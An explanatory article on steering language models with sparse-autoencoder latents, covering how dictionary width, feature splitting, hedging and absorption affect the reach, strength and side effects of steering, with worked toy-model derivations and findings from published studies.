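# How Dictionary Width, Feature Splitting and Absorption Affect the Precision of Steering with Sparse Autoencoders

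## How a sparse-autoencoder latent steers a model, and what precision means

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that breaks a language model's internal activity into a large set of learned directions, only a few of which are active at any moment. Researchers built SAEs to interpret that activity, since many of the directions correspond to concepts a person can name, such as a famous bridge, a bug in a program, or the first letter of a word. They can also steer the model by adding one of these directions to its activity as it runs, or subtracting one, which changes the text it produces. SAEs range from about sixteen thousand directions to tens of millions, and researchers disagree over whether a larger set gives more precise control or only more directions that each have a smaller effect.

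### Activations and directions

A language model handles text as a row of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it holds a list of numbers, typically a few thousand of them, and a stack of layers revises the list step by step. These numbers are the model's activations. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of models, describe the list as a shared channel, the residual stream, from which every layer reads and to which every layer adds. Leaving out some rescaling, layer $\ell$ computes

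$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Attention (Attn) carries information from one token to another. The MLP transforms the sum up to that point, $h'_\ell$, token by token. Because later layers work from the running sum, a vector added to it at one layer reaches all the layers after it.

A list of $n$ numbers is also a point in $n$-dimensional space, and the linear representation hypothesis is that concepts correspond to directions in that space. Projecting an activation onto a concept's direction should show how strongly the concept is present, and adding the direction should move the model's behaviour towards the concept. The strong version of the hypothesis covers all concepts, the weak version only some. Barez and colleagues find good support for the weak version, including the success of simple linear classifiers at detecting concepts from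 activations. They also list a number of counterexamples to the strong version, such as algorithms that depend on non-linear transformations and concepts that span several interacting subspaces. Steering with an SAE needs only the weak version, but a concept without its own direction cannot be steered along a single direction.

The individual numbers in the list, the neurons, are poor targets for steering because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. A common explanation is superposition, in which the model stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are nearly but not exactly at right angles. This too is a hypothesis, and neurons with mixed responses can arise without it. If it is right, a push along one concept's direction is also a slight push along many others.

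### Encoding and decoding

An SAE looks for the directions without any labels to guide it. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, which presents a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, set the network out as two steps. The encoder turns an activation $x$ into a list $z$ of $M$ numbers, where $M$ is much larger than $n$, and the decoder turns that list back into an approximation of $x$:

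$$z(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x}(z) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i\, d_i$$

Each of the $M$ entries is a latent. Its decoder direction $d_i$ is one column of the matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$, and its value $z_i$ is the amount of that direction in the rebuilt activation. A latent fires on a token when its value there is above zero. Lieberum and colleagues use "latent" to distinguish the learned entry from the "feature", the concept that the model itself may represent. Earlier papers often call both features, which makes it easy to assume that they coincide.

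The function $\sigma$ keeps most latents at zero. In the Gemma Scope SAEs it is a JumpReLU, which passes a latent's input through unchanged if it exceeds a threshold learned for that latent and otherwise returns zero. Training then minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}(z(x)) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, \lVert z(x) \rVert_0$$

The left-hand term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The right-hand term counts the latents that fire, and the coefficient $\lambda$ sets how heavily each one is penalised. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) trained SAEs on Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet and instead penalised the sum of the latents' values (an L1 penalty). That is easier to optimise, but it pulls the values down even where the concept is plainly present. Gemma Scope also fixes every decoder direction at length one, so that a latent's value is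 the length of the vector it contributes.

Dictionary width, $M$, is the number of latents in a sparse autoencoder (SAE). It ranges from about 16 thousand to about 1 million in the main Gemma Scope release, and Templeton and colleagues went up to 34 million. With other things equal, a wider SAE reconstructs activations more faithfully at the same sparsity, and its typical latent fires more rarely. Width doesn't measure how many concepts an SAE has found, partly because some latents may be dead, meaning that they never fire on a large sample of text. In the three SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet, tested over ten million tokens, roughly 2 per cent of latents were dead at a width of 1 million, 35 per cent at 4 million and 65 per cent at 34 million. The largest dictionary therefore had something like 12 million working latents, about 12 times as many as the smallest.

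L0 is the average number of latents that fire on a token. It is controlled by $\lambda$: a larger $\lambda$ penalizes active latents more, which lowers L0 and makes the SAE sparser. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) argues that a badly chosen L0, which can be too low, makes an SAE learn the wrong latents. It puts the right value for layer 12 of the model Gemma-2-2B at around 200 to 250, while most of the open SAEs it surveyed are below 100. L0 also affects when a latent fires. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for latents that track the first letter of a word. In very sparse SAEs, such a latent seldom fired on the wrong letter but missed many words with the right one. In less sparse SAEs, it fired on the wrong letter more often but missed fewer words. Width and L0 are set separately, so a narrow and a wide SAE being compared can easily differ in sparsity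 too.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, describe a latent's encoder as a detector and its decoder as a generator. A good detector may have to use incidental signals to tell its concept from similar ones, so its weights need not resemble the concept. For that reason they, like most other researchers, take the decoder direction as the latent's representation of the concept. Steering adds this direction to the model's activations.

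### Adding, clamping and ablating

Additive steering is the simplest operation. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, writes it as

$$x' = x + \alpha\, d_f$$

where $d_f$ is the decoder direction of the chosen latent $f$ and $\alpha$ is the size of the push. The encoder plays no part, and once someone has chosen the latent, the rest of the SAE could be thrown away.

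Raw values of $\alpha$ cannot be compared across models, because activations differ greatly in length. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports average lengths of about 1577 in a Qwen model, 772 in a Gemma model and 35 in a Llama model at the steered layers, so it uses pushes of up to 1000, 400 and 10 respectively. Even then, the largest push is about 63 per cent of the average activation length in Qwen and 29 per cent in Llama. A claim that one latent needs a bigger push than another is meaningful only if each push is measured relative to the length of the surrounding activations.

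Clamping sets the latent's own value to a chosen number $c$ and leaves the other latents alone. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the edited list. This would do some damage by itself, because the reconstruction is never perfect: the SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet account for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations, which can leave a good deal out. The usual remedy, which Jørgensen and Hansen take over from Templeton and colleagues, is to compute the reconstruction error first and add it back at the end:

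$$e = x - \hat{x}(z(x)), \qquad x' = \hat{x}(z_{\text{edited}}) + e$$

Here $z_{\text{edited}}$ is $z(x)$ with entry $f$ replaced by $c$. Since the decoder is linear and only one entry has changed, nearly everything cancels, and what remains is

$$x' = x + \big(c - z_f(x)\big)\, d_f$$

So clamping also adds a multiple of the decoder direction. The difference is that the multiple now depends on $z_f(x)$, which is to say on whether the encoder made the latent fire on this token, and how strongly. Ablation is the case $c = 0$, where the formula subtracts exactly as much of the direction as the latent was contributing. Suppose that a latent has the value 8 on one token and is silent on another:

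| Operation | Vector added to the activation | Token where the latent is at 8 | Token where the latent is silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive steering, $\alpha = 5$ | $\alpha\, d_f$ | $+5\, d_f$ | $+5\, d_f$ |
| Clamping to $c = 5$ | $(c - z_f)\, d_f$ | $-3\, d_f$ | $+5\, d_f$ |
| Ablation | $-z_f\, d_f$ | $-8\, d_f$ | nothing |

A clamp meant to amplify a concept (middle row) weakens it wherever it was already strong, and Duan chose additive steering to avoid such sign flips. Ablation (bottom row) cannot remove a concept where its latent does not fire. Additive steering with the same latent does not have this problem, at least not directly, because it does not use the encoder.

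The further a clamp goes beyond a latent's normal range, the less the latent's firing pattern matters. In the best-known demonstration, Templeton and colleagues clamped a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its maximum value, and Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. The latent's value on any token lies between zero and the maximum, so the clamp adds its direction multiplied by between nine and ten times the maximum. The encoder can therefore change the push by at most a tenth, which makes a clamp of this size nearly the same as additive steering. The latent was silent in the text they steered, so there the clamp was equivalent to adding a fixed multiple of the direction.

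Clamping a latent below zero also works where ablation has no effect, because it subtracts the latent's direction even where the latent is inactive. Templeton and colleagues clamped a latent that fires on errors in computer code. When they set it to three times its maximum, the model invented an error message for a correct program. When they set it to minus five times its maximum and gave the model a program with a misspelt variable, the model predicted the output the program would have produced without the mistake.

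### Reach, strength and side effects

These demonstrations show that a latent can change a model's behavior, but not how precisely. Steering is precise when it affects the whole intended concept (reach), requires only a modest push (strength), and changes little else (side effects). A latent can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

Suppose someone wants a model to bring sport into whatever it writes. A baseball latent might need only light steering and leave the sentences fluent and on topic, but tennis and swimming would never come up. Its strength and side effects are fine, but its reach is poor. A latent for competition in general would cover every sport, but it would also bring in elections and lawsuits. A latent that fires on all kinds of sport might still affect the output so weakly that getting any sport at all takes steering strong enough to break the grammar. Reach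 also matters when the aim is to keep sport out, since ablating the baseball latent would not remove football.

A latent's reach depends on the target. The baseball latent is excellent for steering toward baseball but too narrow for steering toward sport in general. This explains a good part of the disagreement about width, since a finer dictionary may be more useful to people with narrow aims than to those with broad ones.

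Existing tests measure precision only in part. AxBench, the benchmark that Jørgensen and Hansen use, has a language model grade each steered text from 0 to 2 on whether it includes the concept, whether it follows the user's instruction and whether it is fluent. The concept grade reflects reach, and the other two reflect side effects. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so one low grade reduces it sharply. Grades of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero anywhere gives zero. This is sensible for ranking methods, but a low overall score does not show which grade was low. A high concept grade also does not show whether steering moved the whole concept or only a narrow part of it. Strength affects the scores indirectly, through the choice of clamp value. AxBench used one value for all latents, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen tried values from 100 to 575 and picked the best for each latent,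 reasoning that latents may need different strengths.

Duan measures side effects in finer detail, using changes inside the model as well as in its predictions. The first measure is stability. Duan steers with the same latent in many contexts, records how the scores for every possible next token change, and checks whether the changes point the same way each time. The second is collateral spread, the number of latents in a later layer that move by more than a small threshold, divided by the size of the effect on the predictions. Without the division, a latent that does nothing would score well.

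A short approximation shows where collateral spread comes from. Let $u_j$ be the value of some latent $j$ in a later layer, and let $\nabla u_j$ be the direction in which the steered activation would have to move to raise that value fastest. For a small push,

$$\Delta u_j \approx \alpha\, \nabla u_j^{\top} d_f$$

The disturbance grows with the size of the push and with the overlap between the two directions. A latent therefore tends to have worse side effects if it needs a large $\alpha$ or if its direction overlaps with many others. Duan offers the formula only as motivation, and real pushes are often too large for it to be accurate.

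Barez and colleagues describe three related checks: whether ablating a latent removes its concept from the model's responses (necessity), whether activating it alone produces the concept (sufficiency), and whether the effect matches the concept and nothing else (specificity). Necessity concerns reach when removing a concept, and sufficiency concerns reach when adding one. The same latent can pass one of these two checks and fail the other. For example, if a model also expresses the concept through other latents, ablating this one changes little, even if adding its direction works well.

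### When one concept becomes several latents

Feature splitting is the main reason to expect dictionary width to affect steering precision. When a feature splits, a concept that one latent represents in a small dictionary splits into two or more narrower latents in a larger one. Chanin and colleagues give an example from a Gemma Scope SAE at layer 0 of Gemma-2-2B, with 16 thousand latents and an L0 of 105. Latent 7112 fires on tokens that begin with a lowercase l and latent 7657 on tokens that begin with a capital L, but no single latent represents "starts with L" in both cases.

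They detect such splits by training a classifier to recognise the concept from the values of $k$ latents, then adding one more latent. If this raises the classifier's F1 score, a combined measure of false alarms and misses, by more than 0.03, they count the extra latent as part of the concept. Adding a second latent raises the score sharply for L but hardly changes it for N, so one latent seems to be enough for N. Because the test uses a single dictionary, it can show that a concept is split between two latents, but not that a narrower SAE has one latent for the whole concept.

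Chanin and colleagues do not consider a split like this necessarily a problem, since both latents are easy to find and some users will prefer them separate. They distinguish it from feature absorption, in which a general latent fails to fire on some of its cases because a more specific latent fires there and carries the general concept's direction. When the split is visible, a user can use one latent to steer toward words that start with a capital L, but would need to find and use both to steer toward all words that start with L. Chanin and colleagues did not steer with the pair, so it is unknown how much either direction alone would affect the whole concept.

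Some splits look like clear improvements. Barez and colleagues describe a latent that fires on "bank" in every sense and is replaced, in a larger dictionary, by one latent for investment banks and another for river banks. They also describe a disappointing outcome, in which a larger dictionary yields a latent that fires on the token "bank" regardless of its meaning. Lieberum and colleagues took splitting as a sign that the extra latents in wide SAEs do not always represent new concepts, and thought it unclear whether this helps or hurts in practice.

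There are four competing views on what this means for steering. Advocates of width hold that wider dictionaries steer more precisely because they give separate latents to concepts that a narrow dictionary mixes together. Sceptics hold that width splits broad concepts into narrower, weaker latents, with parts of each concept absorbed into latents for something else. Supporters of structured dictionaries blame the usual way of training SAEs more than their size. They hope for better results from designs such as the Matryoshka SAE, whose first latents must reconstruct the activation without the later ones so that general concepts keep their own latents. Others think the dictionary matters less than which latents the user chooses, how the user combines them and how strongly the user steers.

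## The case for wider dictionaries: finer concepts and less mixing

An SAE gives direct control only over concepts that have a latent. If someone wants Claude 3 Sonnet to write about Alcatraz, but their dictionary has a latent for San Francisco and none for the prison, they can amplify the San Francisco latent and hope that Alcatraz appears. Advocates of wider dictionaries argue that these have latents for concepts that narrower ones leave out. They also argue that training a narrow dictionary mixes parts of the missing concepts into the directions of the latents it does have, so steering with one of those latents adds the whole mixture.

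### Rarer concepts need wider dictionaries

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on the 512-neuron MLP of a one-layer language model. Where a small dictionary had one latent, a large one often had several. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, cite the example of base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. One base64 latent in a small dictionary became three in a larger one: one for letters, one for digits and one for base64 that encodes plain text.

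Templeton and colleagues saw the same thing in Claude 3 Sonnet, with dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents. A single San Francisco latent in the smallest dictionary corresponds to two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. The largest also has latents for places in the city such as Alcatraz and the Presidio. Other latents in the wider dictionaries seem to be new. For example, the 4-million and 34-million dictionaries both have a group of earthquake latents, but none of the nearest latents in the 1-million dictionary is about earthquakes.

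A wide dictionary can also separate concepts that meet in a single word. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the five most active latents in the 34-million dictionary are:

- one for the bridge itself
- one for the word "bridge" in several languages
- one for phrases that contain "Golden Gate"
- one for "Bridge" as part of a bridge's name
- one for famous landmarks

In principle, a user could steer towards the landmark without also promoting the word.

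Templeton and colleagues tested which concepts get a latent, using 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. For each concept, they gave Sonnet a phrase naming it and noted the five most active latents on the last token. Sonnet then described what each latent fires on, and a person judged whether any description was specific to the concept.

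The results depended heavily on how often the concept's name occurs in the training text. Common elements almost always had a latent, and rare ones usually did not. In all three dictionaries, a concept had an even chance of having its own latent at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of working latents. Combined with the shares of dead latents, this rule gives the following rough thresholds:

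| Dictionary width | Working latents | Frequency that gives an even chance of a latent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1.0 million | about once in 1 million tokens |
| 4 million | 2.7 million | about once in 3 million tokens |
| 34 million | 12 million | about once in 12 million tokens |

By the same rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs about a billion working latents. Even the largest dictionary was therefore far from complete. Sonnet can list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60 per cent of the boroughs. They thought they had probably found orders of magnitude fewer concepts than the model contains. Finding the rest by the same method, in every layer, would take more computation than training the model.

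It is unclear whether a concept's frequency in the SAE's training text or in Sonnet's matters here, because the two texts are very similar and a concept that is rare in one is rare in the other. If the SAE's text matters, someone interested in London boroughs could train a modest dictionary on text about London instead of a huge one on general text. The study also counts a latent as present if it fires on the right concept, which does not guarantee that its direction steers well.

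The steering demonstrations by Templeton and colleagues don't show whether a wider dictionary makes steering more precise. Of the thirteen latents they identify as used for steering in the main part of the paper, nine come from the 1-million-latent dictionary, including those for code errors, secrecy and sycophantic praise, and four come from the 34-million one, including those for the Golden Gate Bridge and scam emails. Clamping a transport infrastructure latent from the smaller dictionary to five times its maximum made Sonnet mention a bridge where it otherwise would not, whereas clamping the Golden Gate latent made it mention that particular bridge. Advocates of width would expect this difference, but the clamps also differed in size, and Templeton and colleagues did not steer towards the same concept from two widths.

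A user may still be able to steer toward a concept that has no latent of its own. Templeton and colleagues point out that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together specify New York City. A user could add both directions, but this would also steer the model toward Chicago and Buffalo, which each fit one of the two descriptions. Another option is to build a direction from examples without using the dictionary, by subtracting the activations on text without the concept from those on text with it. Templeton and colleagues tried this for a few concepts, using the same handful of examples that had led them to a latent. In most cases the direction did not change the model's behaviour as intended, even where the latent had. They do not conclude that the method is bad in general, since it may need more examples. With an existing latent, the user does not have to collect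 those examples.

### Why a narrow dictionary mixes concepts

A missing latent also affects the latents around it. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Feature Hedging* that if an SAE has too few latents for the concepts in its data, and those concepts are correlated, training causes a latent to take in parts of correlated concepts that have no latent of their own. They call this feature hedging. Bricken and colleagues had expected training on squared error to avoid rewarding such mixtures. In the simplest case that Chanin and colleagues study, two concepts occur independently and the latent does not mix them, but it does mix them when one concept makes the other more or less likely.

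The toy model has two concepts, whose directions $f_1$ and $f_2$ have length one and are at right angles. Each activation is the sum of the directions of the concepts present. The SAE has only one latent, so it cannot represent the two concepts separately. Ideally, the latent would represent $f_1$ and ignore $f_2$.

Suppose first that $f_2$ is a child of $f_1$, meaning that it never occurs without it, as baseball never occurs without sport. Chanin and colleagues consider a simplified SAE whose encoder and decoder share one direction $l$ of length one, and they calculate the loss as $l$ turns from $f_1$ towards $f_2$. If $\theta$ is the angle of the turn, then

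$$l = \cos\theta\, f_1 + \sin\theta\, f_2$$

The SAE rebuilds an activation $a$ as its projection onto $l$, which leaves a squared error of $\lVert a \rVert^2 - (l \cdot a)^2$. This comes to $\sin^2\theta$ when only the parent is present, and to $1 - \sin 2\theta$ when both are. Let $p_1$ be the probability of the parent alone and $p_{12}$ the probability of both together. The expected error is then

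$$E(\theta) = p_1 \sin^2\theta + p_{12}\,(1 - \sin 2\theta)$$

At $\theta = 0$ the latent represents the parent perfectly and misses the child completely. A small turn adds about $\theta^2$ to the error on the parent alone but takes about $2\theta$ off the error on the pair. Since $\theta^2$ is much smaller than $2\theta$ when $\theta$ is small, some turn always reduces the expected error, however rare the child is. The best angle satisfies

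$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{2\,p_{12}}{p_1}$$

Chanin and colleagues plot the loss for particular probabilities instead of solving for the minimum, and their curves agree with the formula. If the parent occurs alone 30 per cent of the time and with the child 10 per cent of the time, the best direction is about 17 degrees away from the parent, and the expected error falls from 0.10 to 0.07. Swapping the two probabilities moves the best direction to about 40 degrees from the parent, almost halfway to the child.

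Penalizing the latent's value doesn't prevent this mixing. When Chanin and colleagues added such a penalty, the loss minimum didn't move, because the child occurs only when the latent is already firing, so mixing it in doesn't make the latent fire more often. They also trained a single-latent SAE without forcing the encoder and decoder to match, on data where the parent was present a quarter of the time and the child in a fifth of those cases. In both the encoder and the decoder, the latent ended up with about a quarter as much of the child's direction as of the parent's, close to the formula's prediction of 0.24.

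The other cases are easier to follow if the latent simply has the value 1 when $f_1$ is present and 0 when it is not. Training then has only the decoder direction $d$ and the constant term $b$ to fit, and the least-squares solution is

$$b = P(f_2 \mid \text{no } f_1)\, f_2$$

$$d = f_1 + \big[P(f_2 \mid f_1) - P(f_2 \mid \text{no } f_1)\big]\, f_2$$

The constant term supplies the amount of $f_2$ to expect when $f_1$ is absent, and the latent supplies the difference that the presence of $f_1$ makes. This simplification gets the direction of the mixing right in all four of the cases that Chanin and colleagues trained, though not its exact size:

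| Relation between the concepts | $P(f_2 \mid f_1)$ | $P(f_2 \mid \text{no } f_1)$ | Predicted share of $f_2$ in $d$ | What the trained latent contained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | only $f_1$ |
| Parent and child | 0.2 | 0 | +0.2 | $f_1$ and some $f_2$ |
| Positively correlated | 0.2 | 0.1 | +0.1 | $f_1$ and some $f_2$, unless the sparsity penalty was high |
| Negatively correlated | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | $f_1$ minus some $f_2$ |

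The sparsity penalty helps in the positively correlated case because $f_2$ sometimes occurs alone there, so a latent that contains some $f_2$ fires on extra tokens. A strong enough penalty prevents this.

A second latent cures the mixing in both correlated cases, and the SAE recovers the two concepts exactly. With parent and child it leads to absorption instead, which stops the parent latent from firing on the child but leaves its decoder direction on $f_1$. For additive steering with the parent latent, which uses only the decoder direction, this is still an improvement on hedging. If a hedged latent's direction is $f_1 + c f_2$, a push of size $\alpha$ gives

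$$x' = x + \alpha f_1 + \alpha c\, f_2$$

Weaker steering shrinks the unwanted term, but it shrinks the wanted term in the same proportion. Steering with a sport latent that has some baseball mixed in would promote baseball more than other sports. If $c$ is negative, steering towards one concept also steers away from the other, even when the user wants both.

The least-squares formula also suggests that the benefit of width depends on the latent. The share $c$ cannot exceed $P(f_2)/P(f_1)$, the frequency of the missing concept divided by the frequency of the latent's own concept. If sport comes up on one token in a thousand, a missing concept that comes up on one in a million can have a share of at most a thousandth in the sport latent's direction. But it could make up much of the direction of a latent for a similarly rare concept. Templeton and colleagues found that the concepts wider dictionaries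 still miss are mostly rarer ones, so latents for broad concepts should become fairly clean at moderate widths, and further width should mainly help latents for narrow concepts. However, this extrapolates from two concepts to millions, and many small contributions could add up.

### Hedging in language-model SAEs

Nobody has a list of a real language model's true concepts to check latents against, so Chanin and colleagues add latents to a trained SAE, train it further, and watch how the old latents change. If an old latent holds part of a concept that gets its own latent, the further training should remove that part, and the old latent's decoder direction should shift along the new latent's.

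They trained each SAE on 250 million tokens, added 64 latents and trained it on another 250 million. For comparison, they trained a copy without the additions on the same tokens. Let $\delta_i$ be the difference between the two versions of old latent $i$'s decoder direction. The hedging degree, averaged over all $L$ old latents, is

$$h = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{i=1}^{L} \Big( \lVert \text{Proj}(\delta_i, W_{\text{new}}) \rVert - \lVert \text{Proj}(\delta_i, W_{\text{rand}}) \rVert \Big)$$

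The first term is the part of the change that lies along the 64 new directions. The second is the part that lies along 64 random directions, which accounts for overlap by chance. The measure uses decoder directions because absorption by a new latent would change the old latent's encoder but not its decoder.

Chanin and colleagues ran the test on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. At layer 12 of Gemma, with widths from 128 to 65,536 latents, hedging fell steeply as width increased. It was far higher at 4,096 latents and below, but no SAE eliminated it, even at 65,536. L0, the number of active latents, mattered much less. Between about 5 and 200, only very sparse BatchTopK SAEs, which keep the largest latent values in each batch, seemed to hedge more. The choice of layer had no large effect.

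This is good evidence that hedging occurs outside toy models, but weaker evidence about how much a user gains from width. The steepest improvement comes at widths of 4,096 and below, and the smallest dictionaries in the main Gemma Scope release are already about four times that size. The measure may also understate hedging in wide dictionaries. Adding 64 latents enlarges a dictionary of 128 by 50 per cent, but one of 65,536 by only about 0.1 per cent. Most latents in the larger dictionary probably have little to do with any of the 64 new concepts, so averaging over all of them lowers the score even if each contains many other concepts that still have no latent.

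Chanin and colleagues also tracked a single latent added to an SAE of 8,192 latents on the same Gemma layer. The new latent came to fire on stylesheets in web pages. Among the existing latents, one for "rel", an HTML attribute that web pages use mainly to link to stylesheets, lost the most of this new direction. Before the addition, steering with the "rel" latent would therefore also have pushed the model towards stylesheets. Chanin and colleagues did not test this, as they did not steer with any of these SAEs. They conjecture that hedging is one reason why SAEs do worse than simpler methods at both steering and detection.

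A wider dictionary should reduce hedging but not eliminate it, since even the 34-million-latent dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet leaves out concepts the model has learned. One drawback of the Matryoshka SAE is that it brings hedging back, because it trains some of its latents as a narrow dictionary.

### New latents, refinements and compounds

Both arguments depend on a wider dictionary adding concepts that the narrower one lacked. There is less to gain if the extra latents only split the old ones into smaller pieces. Leask and colleagues tested this by moving latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one, a procedure they call SAE stitching. They used eight SAEs for the small language model GPT-2, with widths from 768 to 98,304, and two from Gemma Scope.

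Leask and colleagues call a latent novel if adding it to the smaller SAE reduces reconstruction error, because it then carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rises, the stitched SAE is representing the same thing twice, and the added latent is a reconstruction latent, which belongs in the smaller SAE only as a replacement for something already there. Testing every combination would take too long, so they sort latents by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. A GPT-2 latent counts as novel if its similarity to every latent in the smaller SAE is below 0.7. For the Gemma SAEs, the threshold is 0.4. The exact proportions of novel and reconstruction latents depend on these thresholds, which they chose after exploring the data.

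Of the 1,536 latents in the larger GPT-2 dictionary, 657 (about 43 per cent) were novel compared with the 768-latent dictionary. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure", and the most similar latents in the smaller dictionary reach a similarity of only about 0.3. Where this latent was active, the smaller SAE's squared reconstruction error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger SAE's rose from 2.23 to 2.52. A narrow dictionary therefore misses some concepts altogether, as advocates of width argue, but more than half of the larger dictionary went to things that the smaller one already represented in some form.

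Leask and colleagues found that some of these reconstruction latents in the larger SAE closely resembled two or more latents in the smaller one, as if training had joined concepts instead of dividing them. They explain this using the example of coloured shapes. A small dictionary can represent three colours and three shapes with six latents, and a blue square activates two of them. A dictionary with nine latents can have one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. Because training penalises every active latent, it favours the nine combinations, even if the model itself represents colour and shape separately.

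To see how common such compounds are, they trained another SAE on the decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 latents. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 latents and used an average of about four to reconstruct each direction. It broke the direction for Albert Einstein into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E. The direction for rugby included parts for Ireland and words starting with R, and the direction for the Android operating system included a part for Californian cities.

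To check the decompositions, Leask and colleagues gave a language model the descriptions of a latent's parts and asked it to pick that latent's description out of five. It was right 73 per cent of the time, compared with the 20 per cent expected from guessing. The parts also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. When Leask and colleagues replaced the meta-SAE's directions with the closest ones from that SAE, the decompositions became only slightly less accurate.

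A wide dictionary can therefore have mixed directions too, but for a different reason. Hedging happens when there are too few latents, and mixing concepts lowers the reconstruction error. With spare latents, a dictionary can form compounds, because using one latent in place of several lowers the sparsity penalty. A compound is at least likely to represent something a person might want. Anyone steering towards Einstein will probably not mind some extra physics and fame, but a tendency to use words beginning with E would be a side effect.

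It is less clear whether a user could get the same result by adding several latents from a narrow dictionary. The meta-SAE explains about 55 per cent of the variance in the wide SAE's directions. The rest may be specific to each latent, in which case a sum of broad directions would only partly reproduce the Einstein latent, and the narrow dictionary could not fully replace the wide one. The unexplained variance may instead reflect the limits of the meta-SAE, which had only 49,152 directions to learn from. Steering with the Einstein latent and with the sum of its parts would help to decide between these explanations, but Leask and colleagues did not do this.

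"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" concludes that no width gives a complete set of indivisible concepts, and advises people to try several widths and keep the one that suits their task. It offers no rule for choosing. The frequency results suggest a rough minimum width, since a concept that appears once in ten million tokens is unlikely to have a latent in a dictionary with one million working latents. Hedging is a reason to go somewhat beyond that minimum, so that closely related concepts have latents too. Going much further makes it harder to steer toward a broad concept, because there are more latents to find. San Francisco as a whole has one latent in the 1-million dictionary and eleven in the 34-million one. The larger dictionary may still be necessary for a user who wants only Alcatraz.

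## The case against width: concepts split and absorbed as dictionaries grow

Finding all eleven San Francisco latents takes effort, but each is recognisably about the city. Sceptics of width worry more about feature absorption, where a latent seems to cover a broad concept but narrower latents activate in its place on some examples. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin and colleagues report absorption in every SAE they tested, and more in wider ones.

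### Why sparsity rewards absorption

The word "short" always starts with S, so in the model the feature for "short" is a child of the feature for "starts with S". An SAE can represent the pair in two ways. It can activate one latent for the letter and another for the word, which is how a person would organise them, or it can build the S direction into the "short" latent and leave the S latent inactive on that word. Both options reconstruct the activation perfectly, but training penalises active latents, so it favours the second option, which needs one instead of two.

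Chanin and colleagues tested this in a toy model like the one for hedging, but with four concepts instead of two. The first concept is present 25 per cent of the time and the others 5 per cent each. They trained an SAE with four latents and an L1 penalty on 100 million activations. When the four concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them exactly. They then made one of the rarer concepts a child of the first, so that it still occurred 5 per cent of the time but never without its parent. The SAE now learned this:

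| Latent | When it fires | Direction it writes |
|---|---|---|
| Parent's latent | parent present, child absent | parent |
| Child's latent | child present | parent + child |
| The other two | their own concept present | their own concept |

Hedging is caused by a shortage of latents, but this SAE had one latent for every concept and still showed absorption. More latents may make absorption worse. A narrow dictionary without a latent for "short" cannot absorb the first-letter feature into it, while a wide dictionary has latents for thousands of words, each of which could absorb that feature for its own word.

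The proof uses a number $\delta$ that runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). Let $f_1$ be the parent's direction and $f_2$ the child's. The encoder directions $e$ and decoder directions $d$ of the two latents are

$$e_1 = f_1 - \delta f_2, \qquad d_1 = f_1$$

$$e_2 = f_2, \qquad d_2 = f_2 + \delta f_1$$

A latent's value is the dot product of its encoder direction with the activation, or zero if that is negative. Only two kinds of activation matter, since the child never occurs alone:

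| Activation | Parent latent | Child latent | Reconstruction | Sum of values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | $1$ | $0$ | $f_1$ | $1$ |
| $f_1 + f_2$ | $1-\delta$ | $1$ | $(1-\delta)f_1 + f_2 + \delta f_1 = f_1 + f_2$ | $2-\delta$ |

The reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$. If $p_1$ is the probability of the parent alone and $p_{12}$ the probability of both together, the expected L1 penalty is proportional to

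$$C(\delta) = p_1 + p_{12}\,(2-\delta)$$

which falls at a constant rate of $p_{12}$ as $\delta$ rises. It is therefore lowest at full absorption whenever the child occurs at all. With the toy model's probabilities, $p_1 = 0.20$ and $p_{12} = 0.05$, the cost falls from 0.30 to 0.25.

The proof assumes that the child's decoder direction can grow longer without penalty, which is not true of many SAEs. If both decoder directions are held at length one, the child latent needs a value of $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$ to write the same vector, and the sum for the pair becomes $1-\delta+\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$. This sum still falls steadily from 2 to about 1.41 as $\delta$ rises from 0 to 1, so the conclusion holds, though the reduction is smaller. The proof also compares only weights of this form. It doesn't rule out a very different solution with an even lower loss, but the SAE that Chanin and colleagues trained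 did learn full absorption.

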